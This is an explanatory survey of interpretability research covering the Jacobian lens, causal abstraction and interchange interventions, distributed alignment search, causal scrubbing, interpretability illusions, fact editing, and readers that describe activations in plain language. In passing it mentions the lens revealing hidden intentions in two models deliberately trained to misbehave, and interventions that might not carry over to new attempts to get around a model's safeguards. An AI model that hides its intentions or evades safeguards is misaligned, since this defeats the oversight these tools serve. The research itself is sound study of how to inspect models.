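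In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a word in the middle of the sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the model's output. The lens also showed signs of hidden intentions in two models trained to misbehave.

To test whether these directions affect the model's output, the researchers prompted it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens direction for the chosen item with that of another item brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also measured each concept's overall direction from the model's activations and split it into a part the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance,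 but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Some difference is expected, because the lens is built from effects on words, but the size of this one is striking. This is another case where most of the variance has little to do with the behaviour being tested.

### What the lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The few lens directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variance in an activation. The lens also averages the effects of very small changes, so it can miss effects that depend on the context or appear only when a change is large.

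The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The absence of a concept from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model is not using it.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the J-lens results on GPT-2. A coding error seems unlikely, since the computed derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes to within one part in a million. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and it may do less of the intermediate reasoning that the lens is meant to reveal.

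Some of the Jacobian lens's noise in early layers comes from how the Jacobian is calculated. The calculation works backwards through every later layer, and errors can build up. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reduces this noise by treating some nonlinear steps, such as the rescaling of activations, as constants during the backward calculation. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens gave it only at layer 14.

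An earlier reading could be more plausible without being more faithful, so the researchers also removed the directions for such intermediate answers and checked how often the model still answered correctly. On nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens direction, though this comparison used only 30 questions. The R-lens had no advantage in reading out intermediate concepts on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

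Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, combined this change with two others in the J++ lens. They grouped similar activations, calculated a Jacobian for each group, and combined the results with learned weights, which mostly discarded groups that gave poor readings. They also filtered out tokens that kept recurring for no good reason. In their evaluations, the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but it is still a single linear map per layer. Discarding readings that look wrong can make a lens more plausible without making it more faithful, so researchers still need to test its readings by intervening on the model.

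## How does causal abstraction test the role an explanation gives to a representation?

Causal abstraction tests an explanation of a network by intervening on the network. The researcher writes the explanation as a small causal model, matches each variable in the model to a part of the network, and then intervenes on both the model and the network. The explanation is faithful if corresponding interventions have the same effect on both. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the method using a network that adds three numbers.

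### Explanations as causal models

In a causal model, each variable has a rule that computes its value from other variables. To intervene on a variable is to override its rule and set the value by hand. A neural network is itself a causal model, with one variable for every number it computes. The explanation is a much smaller one. For a network that adds x, y and z, it might be

S = x + y
output = S + z

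An alignment map says which part of the activation corresponds to S and how to translate the numbers there into a value of S. *Causal Abstraction* then requires that

translation of (network after an intervention) = explanation after the translated intervention

We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the explanation.

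The explanation can, and sometimes should, leave out most of what the network contains. *Causal Abstraction* borrows an example from the philosopher Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is the better variable because it groups shades whose differences don't affect whether the bird pecks.

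### Swapping a sum

Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions, which set the chosen part of the activation, or site, only to values that the network itself produces. Most arbitrary values never occur when the network runs, so it would be unclear what value of S they stand for. In an interchange intervention, the base is the input that the network is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the inserted activation.

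Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. If we insert this value while the network processes the base, the explanation predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer for either input. If the site held only x, and y and z reached the output by another route, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

A single swap cannot settle what the site holds. Each number in this source is 3 higher than in the base, so a site that held only y or only z would also give 9. Researchers therefore run many swaps and compute the IIA, the share that the explanation predicts correctly:

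IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, site from s) = C(b, S from s)]

Here N is the network's output, C is the explanation's output, b is the base and s is the source. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all n pairs tested.

If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs. If the site holds only x, the network outputs the source's x plus the base's y and z. This matches the prediction only when the base and the source have the same y, which happens for one pair in ten.

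| What the site holds | Output after the swap above | IIA over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, which later layers add to z | 12 | 100% |
| x and y separately, which later layers add to z | 12 | 100% |
| x only | 9 | 10% |
| x + y + z | 15 | 10% |
| x + y, which later layers ignore | 6 | 6.7% |

All five networks add correctly on ordinary inputs. A linear probe could read x + y perfectly from the site that later layers ignore, but that site has the lowest IIA. The site that holds x + y + z fails because the intervention copies the source's z as well as its x + y. A high IIA therefore requires the site to carry the content the explanation names, later layers to use that content as the explanation predicts, and nothing else at the site to affect the output.

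However, we cannot tell from IIA whether the network has already added x and y at the site or only stores them there separately. To find out, we have to look for a smaller part of the site that holds x alone.

### Looking for directions instead of neurons

The test also depends on looking in the right place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network has to say whether two statements p and q, each 1 if true and 0 if false, are both true. Its two hidden units are

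h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The explanation is "one part of the layer holds p, another holds q, and the output combines them".

Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. If h₁ is the site for p, inserting its value from the source should change the answer to yes. But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the answer is still no, and the explanation seems to be wrong.

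The failure comes from treating each unit as a variable. The network has rotated p and q by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. If we rotate the layer back, one coordinate is exactly p and the other is exactly q. If we then swap the coordinate for p and return to the original units, we get h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the network outputs yes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. If R is the rotation and k the number of directions set aside for the variable, each swap produces

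h_new = R⁻¹(first k entries of R·h_source, remaining entries of R·h_base)

DAS keeps the network and the explanation fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent so that the network's output after a swap matches the explanation's prediction as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which R can be any learnable invertible function. With a more flexible map, the search can find variables that a rotation would miss, but a high score is also easier to reach.

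### Comparing pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs (AABB) or within neither (ABCD), and no if they match within only one (ABCC). The trained network solved this task perfectly, including for objects it had never seen.

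According to one explanation, the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, this explanation reached an IIA of 100%, where chance is about 50%. Aligning its variables with groups of individual neurons instead of directions gave an IIA of 73% at best. A rival explanation, in which the layer stores the first object's identity and all comparison happens later, stayed at chance.

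They then looked for the identity of the first object in a smaller part of the directions for "the first pair matches". The IIA was again at chance, which suggests that the network had computed the relation rather than just storing the objects side by side.

The researchers got a different result with a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The explanation that layer 9 holds the relation between the two words ("a taxi is a car") also reached an IIA of 100%. But they could split the directions for this relation almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. As with x and y stored separately, swapping both words together has the same effect as swapping the relation. The published scores for both experiments come from the data used to train the rotations, so they measure how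 well an alignment can fit but not how well it generalises.

### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four explanations, each describing a procedure that would solve the task perfectly, so they could not choose between them from correct answers alone. They also extended DAS to learn how many directions each variable needs.

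| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The explanations that use the limits lead to some surprising predictions. Suppose the base question is whether $1 is between $2 and $6, and the source question is whether $9 is between $3 and $8. The answer to both is no. But $9 is above the source's lower limit and $1 is below the base's upper limit, so transferring "above the lower limit" from the source to the base should make Alpaca answer yes.

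Each score is the best over many positions in the text, seven layers and three training runs, which raises every explanation's score. But the explanations based on the midpoint and the range had the same advantage and scored only 10 to 12 points above a random rotation, while those that use the limits scored 36 to 40 points above it.

The alignments also transferred to new conditions. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it, unchanged, on $2.51 to $5.51, where its IIA was 95%. Other rotations still reached 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text in front of the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The same search on the first layer of an untrained network of the same size reached an IIA of at most 69%, about what always predicting the most common answer would give, and this fell to 0% under the new conditions.

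Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two limits separately and combines the results. The evidence for this is good, but an IIA of 86% does not rule out other mechanisms, and the explanation does not account for Alpaca's mistakes. A low IIA is harder to interpret, because the network may store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the right explanation may be one that nobody has tried.

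### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a related test. An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

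In the addition example, replacing the value at the site for S with the value from another input that has the same x + y should not change the output. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (3, 0, 7), S is 3 for both, so the output should stay at 6. If the site held only x, the output would be 3 + 2 + 3 = 8.

A site that holds x + y would pass this check even if later layers ignored it. Causal scrubbing catches the error because it also replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs, which would destroy the route by which x and y actually reach the output. An interchange intervention, by contrast, leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so an explanation can score well while describing only part of the computation. On Alpaca, for example, the explanation that included only the lower limit had the highest IIA.

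Redwood Research tested a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. In their explanation, some attention components check that the sequence has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one. Another checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. They measured how much of the network's performance survived when they replaced activations with ones from other inputs, where 0% is the performance with randomly shuffled labels. When they specified how the counting components work, 88% survived. When they specified the other component instead, 84% survived, and with both, 72% did. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. The test of the most detailed one combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

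They also tested a popular account of induction heads, which are attention components that continue repeated patterns. If the text contained "A B" earlier, an induction head predicts B after the next A. A simple version of the account recovered 35% of a two-layer model's performance. A version that allowed information to flow along several more routes recovered 86%.

Causal scrubbing only allows swaps between inputs on which the variable has exactly the same value, which is awkward for continuous quantities, where swapping nearly equal values would make more sense. The test is also hard to pass. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up that line of work within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and would rather judge methods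 by how well they do on practical tasks. The low scores seem to me to count more against the explanations than against the test, since simple accounts of small networks had looked convincing until someone scored them.

### When an explanation fits only partly

A single failed swap is enough to refute exact causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* therefore defines approximate abstraction, which requires choosing how to measure the similarity of two results, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the similarities in one number. IIA scores each pair of results as the same or different and averages the scores. Other choices can give a different impression. For the site that holds only x, the IIA is 10%, the average error in the output is 3.3, and the largest error is 9.

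An interchange intervention accuracy of 70% could mean that the explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or right for some inputs and misleading for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues propose combining several causal models, each of which explains some of the inputs. They studied a GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers, and its middle layers seemed to have added the first two for some inputs but not yet for others.

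Their method has three steps:

1. For each explanation, test swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs.
2. Find the explanation that reaches a chosen IIA on the largest group of inputs, and assign those inputs to it. Repeat with the inputs that are left.
3. Assign any remaining inputs to a trivial explanation that makes no claim about intermediate steps.

The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs to which it assigns a nontrivial explanation. On a task with 64 logical expressions, no single explanation covered more than about half of the inputs at a required IIA of 100%, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, single explanations already covered every input, so combining them gained nothing.

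Combining explanations makes it clearer what a middling score means, but it also makes success easier. This is because the method groups inputs by which explanation fits them and scores only swaps within each group. The result would be more convincing if the groups followed a rule that someone could state in advance, such as "the network adds the first two numbers early when both are small", and if that rule held for new inputs.

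### The case for this standard

The best argument for causal abstraction is that it tests content and role together and makes predictions that can easily be wrong. *Causal Abstraction* contrasts neural networks with the weather and the economy, which scientists also explain using a few large-scale variables. In a network, researchers can measure and change every number exactly, so there is little excuse for explanations that merely sound right.

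We can write the earlier claim, that a chatbot refused to recommend a wine because it represented the user as a child, as a causal model. The model has a variable for whether the user is a child, and the chatbot refuses if the user is a child and the question is about alcohol. If we transfer the representation of this variable from a child's conversation to an adult's question about wine, the chatbot should refuse. If we transfer it to an adult's question about cheese, the chatbot should still answer. If we transfer it from an adult's conversation to the child's question about wine, the chatbot should recommend one. If the representation actually tracked misspellings, these predictions would fail in a test that included adults who spell badly and children who spell well. If the chatbot refused every question about alcohol, it would still refuse the child's question after the transfer from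 the adult's conversation.

Passing such tests does not prove an explanation correct. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient. They also point out that coming up with an explanation, which researchers must do before testing it, is difficult for complex tasks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where".

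Sun and Toneva try to reduce the difficulty by testing whether two networks work in the same way without first specifying how either one works. They create variants of each network by changing the parts that do not affect its behaviour, then check whether activations are about as similar between the two networks' variants as between variants of the same network. By this measure, Pythia models of very different sizes complete sentences like the one about Mary and John in the same way, so an explanation of the smallest might also apply to the largest.

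## Can an explanation pass causal tests and still be wrong?

An explanation can score 100% on interchange interventions and still misdescribe the network. The score depends on how the researchers searched for the representation, how swapping activations affected later layers, and which rival explanations they tried. A correct explanation can also fail these tests, because networks often store the same information in more than one place.

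### When the alignment map solves the task

DAS restricts the alignment map to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as one could list all finite texts.
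2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give every variable in the algorithm a place, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Since an activation identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute the value a variable should have on that input, write it into one coordinate, and keep everything else about the input in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map computes the output the algorithm predicts and translates the result back into an activation that leads to that output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

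In the earlier addition example, the explanation that the network first adds x and y predicted an output of 12 after the swap. An unrestricted map can decode both inputs from their activations, calculate 12, and pass on an activation that makes the later layers output 12. Another map could produce the output predicted by the explanation that the network first adds y and z. Both explanations could therefore get perfect scores without our learning how the network adds.

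Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for a network that compares two pairs of objects, the task used earlier to test DAS. Linear maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests that the results of the two comparisons are harder to isolate there. With a nonlinear map, a small invertible neural network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still reached over 80% IIA on randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing.

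They repeated the experiment on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Nonlinear maps reached a perfect score on randomly initialised models of every size, although the two smallest models never learn the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover these models, but the problem occurs in them too.

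### What each limit on the map assumes

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. A linear map such as a rotation cannot multiply its inputs together or compare them, so if the explanation involves such steps, the network has to perform them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear maps rose during training roughly along with the model's own accuracy, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. We would expect the linear maps' pattern from a test that measures something about the network.

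But the restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store each variable in its own set of directions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this, including a study in which language models seemed to represent numbers along a helix. If the assumption is wrong, a correct explanation may get a low score. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because of their results, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

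Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but prefer simple ones. This assumes that networks store the information they use in a form that is simple to extract, and that researchers can agree on a measure of simplicity. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra IIA would justify a more complex map. Researchers had the same dispute over probes, which control tasks and code length only partly resolved.

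A third option is to require the map to work on unseen data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia maps on sentences with names not seen in training, IIA was low. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so whether this requirement rules out a map depends on how the unseen data differ from the training data.

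This requirement assumes the least about how networks store information, but it isn't enough by itself. A map that had learned to spot the repeated name, whatever the names were, would pass even though it was performing the computation attributed to the network. Researchers therefore also need to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there, its success on the trained network is poor evidence about anything the network learned.

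### A pathway that the swap creates

An explanation that uses a linear map can also pass causal tests and still be wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along a single direction can produce the predicted output through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

In their smallest example, a model takes a number x, computes the hidden activation h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first entry is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output. Only the third entry carries x to the output.

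Let x be 1 for the base and 5 for the source, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two entries. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so both directions have an IIA of 100%. The disconnected entry supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant entry lets that difference affect the output. The network never uses the dormant entry without a swap.

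The feedforward parts of a transformer can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 hidden units that feed into a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that tells GPT-2 which name comes first in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched the feedforward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

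| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the feedforward part | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction among those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the feedforward layer had a far larger effect than swapping the whole layer, which would be odd if the layer normally carried the information. Removing the disconnected part of that direction also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues consider it genuine.

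### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the feedforward direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and argue that measuring the shift in preference hides this. For example, if a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer. Three components that each shifted the preference by half would reverse it.

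Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for a disconnected part would reject the genuine direction in the small example. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. However, this result depends on the vector's reduced length. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the output reaches 5. The same is then true for the misleading direction, because both directions point the same way once their disconnected parts are removed. The check therefore cannot distinguish them in this small network. It is more likely to work in GPT-2, where hundreds of dimensions remain connected.

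The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward part. They would treat a well-supported case of a dormant pathway as a discovery about the network's causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is what could control the output, but a swap that works only through a dormant pathway is misleading about how the network normally produces that output.

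### Activations that no input produces

No input gives the small network the activation (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* argues that interventions often create such activations, even when every inserted value is normal. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. The researchers found that DAS, SAE reconstructions, and patches that add the average difference between two groups all moved activations away from their usual distribution.

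A departure from normal activations doesn't undermine most claims if later layers are unaffected by it. Otherwise, it may activate a hidden pathway whose effects may appear only in some contexts. In one toy network, a patch switches the answer from B to A in one context, as intended, but also activates a unit that is silent on all normal inputs. In certain other contexts, this unit makes the patched network answer C, which it would not do without the patch. Someone who tested only the first context would report that the patch had worked.

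In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how easily such pathways mislead searches. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and they could be switched off to see which successful interventions depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more conspicuous kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successful interventions on this task got most of their effect from the planted pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%.

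Liu and Chen found that distance from normal activations is an unreliable way to screen out bad interventions. Its AUROC for picking out successes that depended on a planted pathway ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the misleading successes were typically closer to the nearest normal activation than the genuine ones were. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses this kind of distance. It flags patched activations more than 2 units from the mean, on a scale adjusted for normal variation, and classes them as pernicious if the patch also has a large enough effect.

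Liu and Chen had better results with a test of the later layers. They reran each patched model while holding the later feedforward units within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The test's AUROC was 0.82 or higher when the planted pathways pushed units outside their normal ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

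They then applied the test to the original models, which had no planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their normal ranges. This suggests that successful interventions rarely relied on conspicuous pathways, but the test would have missed almost all subtler ones.

A penalty can also discourage DAS from using hidden pathways. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised directions that produced unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on conspicuous pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. However, when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, most of its remaining successes were false even with the penalty.

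### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Being able to change a fact by editing one layer does not prove that the layer stored the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, recalled correctly. To locate a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, restored the normal activations in a few layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer.

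Editing generally did not work better where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits had an average success score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Since editing worked almost everywhere, there was little variation for tracing to predict.

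Dormant pathways may explain why editing is so easy. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit of this kind has approximately the same effect as a swap along one direction, so it can create a new route to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact. The results show that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was originally stored, but they do not show that causal tracing locates facts wrongly. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate them.

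### Several explanations with perfect scores

More than one explanation can pass even without a hidden pathway. If a layer stores x, y and z separately and the next layer adds all three at once, the explanation "the network first adds x and y" is wrong but still has an IIA of 100%, as in the earlier addition example. The explanation "the network first adds y and z" is also wrong, and it also has an IIA of 100% if we match the sum to the entries for y and z instead.

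*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looks for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. It counts two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. The researchers tried two algorithms for this task, and each had an IIA of 100% in several places in the network. Many parts of the network could also do the task alone, and each had more than one consistent interpretation.

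One response is that explanations don't have to be unique. If an explanation only needs to predict what a network will do, or let someone control it, several may serve equally well. The researchers discuss this view. They also discuss stricter criteria for people who want a single explanation, and combining several kinds of evidence. In the addition example, swapping only the entry for x would count against both explanations.

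Two explanations may also differ only in wording. Sun and Toneva count them as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, adding x and y first is a different explanation from adding y and z first, because a network that stores only x + y and z implements the first but not the second.

To check their method for comparing networks, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the list and two use counting. The average similarity score was 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method detected degrees of difference. But it also relies on an assumption about how networks store information, because it compares activations by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the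 other.

### When two causes each suffice

Causal tests can also reject a correct explanation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy in which rocks shatter a bottle. If two rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and either would have been enough, the bottle still shatters when one rock is taken away. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A test that changes one cause at a time would miss both rocks, just as ablating two duplicate entries one at a time misses both.

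Suppose two entries of a layer both hold p, which is 1 or 0, and the network answers yes if at least one of them is 1. If p is 1, changing only one entry to 0 has no effect on the answer. If p is 0, changing only one entry to 1 switches the answer to yes. If 1 and 0 are equally common, swaps of a single entry match the prediction 75% of the time, failing only when the source has p = 0 and the base has p = 1. Swapping both entries together gives an IIA of 100%.

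Mueller argues that such redundancy is common in neural networks, where many units in a layer act at the same time and some are likely to have similar effects. Researchers can often remove a large part of a network's weights with little loss in performance. The problem affects ablation, where other components can also compensate for the missing one, and any other method that intervenes on one of many simultaneous causes.

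Researchers should change the candidate causes together, as with ablation, and test both directions by adding the content where it was absent and removing it where it was present. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and a layer with 3,072 units has about 4.7 million pairs. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about which units might duplicate one another. A failed swap of one component shows little unless they have looked for duplicates.

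### What a causal result should report

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is weak evidence for an explanation if a wrong explanation could easily have scored just as high. To judge this, readers need to know which family of maps the researchers searched and what score the same search reaches in an untrained network of the same design. They also need the score on inputs that differ from the training data in a relevant way, such as new names or a new question format.

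Finally, readers need to know how large the intervention was, including how far the changed activations lie from normal ones. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Measuring distance can fail to reveal hidden pathways, so it also helps to report whether later layers behave as they do in normal runs that give the same answer.

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. For example, if changing an activation makes a model refuse a request, the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but the model may have other refusal mechanisms, and the effect may not carry over to new attempts to get around its safeguards.

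The study of how Alpaca checks a price range did well on most of these points, since it included an untrained network and new inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* later found that swaps in this experiment pushed activations outside their normal distribution. The paper also reports retraining the rotation with an extra loss term that pulls each changed activation towards normal activations with the same values of the explanation's variables. This kept the changed activations closer to the normal distribution without lowering IIA, so the original score probably did not depend on the most extreme activations. The paper notes that a smaller departure from the normal distribution makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

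## How faithful are explanations of activations written in plain language?

Researchers can train a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in sentences. These descriptions are easier to read than a probe's score or a lens's list of words, and they can express claims those tools cannot, such as "the model suspects that the user is a native Russian speaker". But the model that writes the description is also a black box, and a fluent description may come from the activation, from general knowledge that model learned in training, or from guesswork.

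### Readers that answer questions

One approach is to train the describing model, or reader, on questions with known answers. LatentQA, a dataset by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, pairs activations with such questions. For example, a prompt tells a chatbot to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The reader receives activations from that conversation and learns to answer a question about how the chatbot engages the user. The reader is often a copy of the model under study.

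Activation oracles are readers trained on a wider mix of tasks. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes how they work. The reader's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. After the reader's second layer, its own activation r at the placeholder becomes

r_new = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

where h is the activation to be explained and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The training tasks include answering questions about a hidden system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions, and predicting the tokens just before or after the activation.

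This training requires answers that researchers already know, but they rarely know much about what a model represents beyond what is obvious from the text. The question can also affect the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated, made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

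### Does the reader need the activation?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers report anything about the target model that the input text would not reveal. It used a benchmark from earlier work, with questions such as which currency a country uses. A reader trained on LatentQA averaged 64% over six kinds of question when given activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama itself averaged 64% when given only the input text and the question. For Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. This benchmark therefore can't show that a reader has learned anything from the activations beyond what the text said.

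Li and colleagues then invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. The reader never saw the biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by people's names, the reader gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, this fell to 3%. With invented names and attributes, the reader got nothing right.

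The zero score is hard to interpret because the target's activations may have held little of this information in a readable form. In a version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on those activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment gives clearer evidence. When the reader had learned about the invented people and the target had not, the reader still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, whereas it would have scored zero if it had reported only the target's knowledge.

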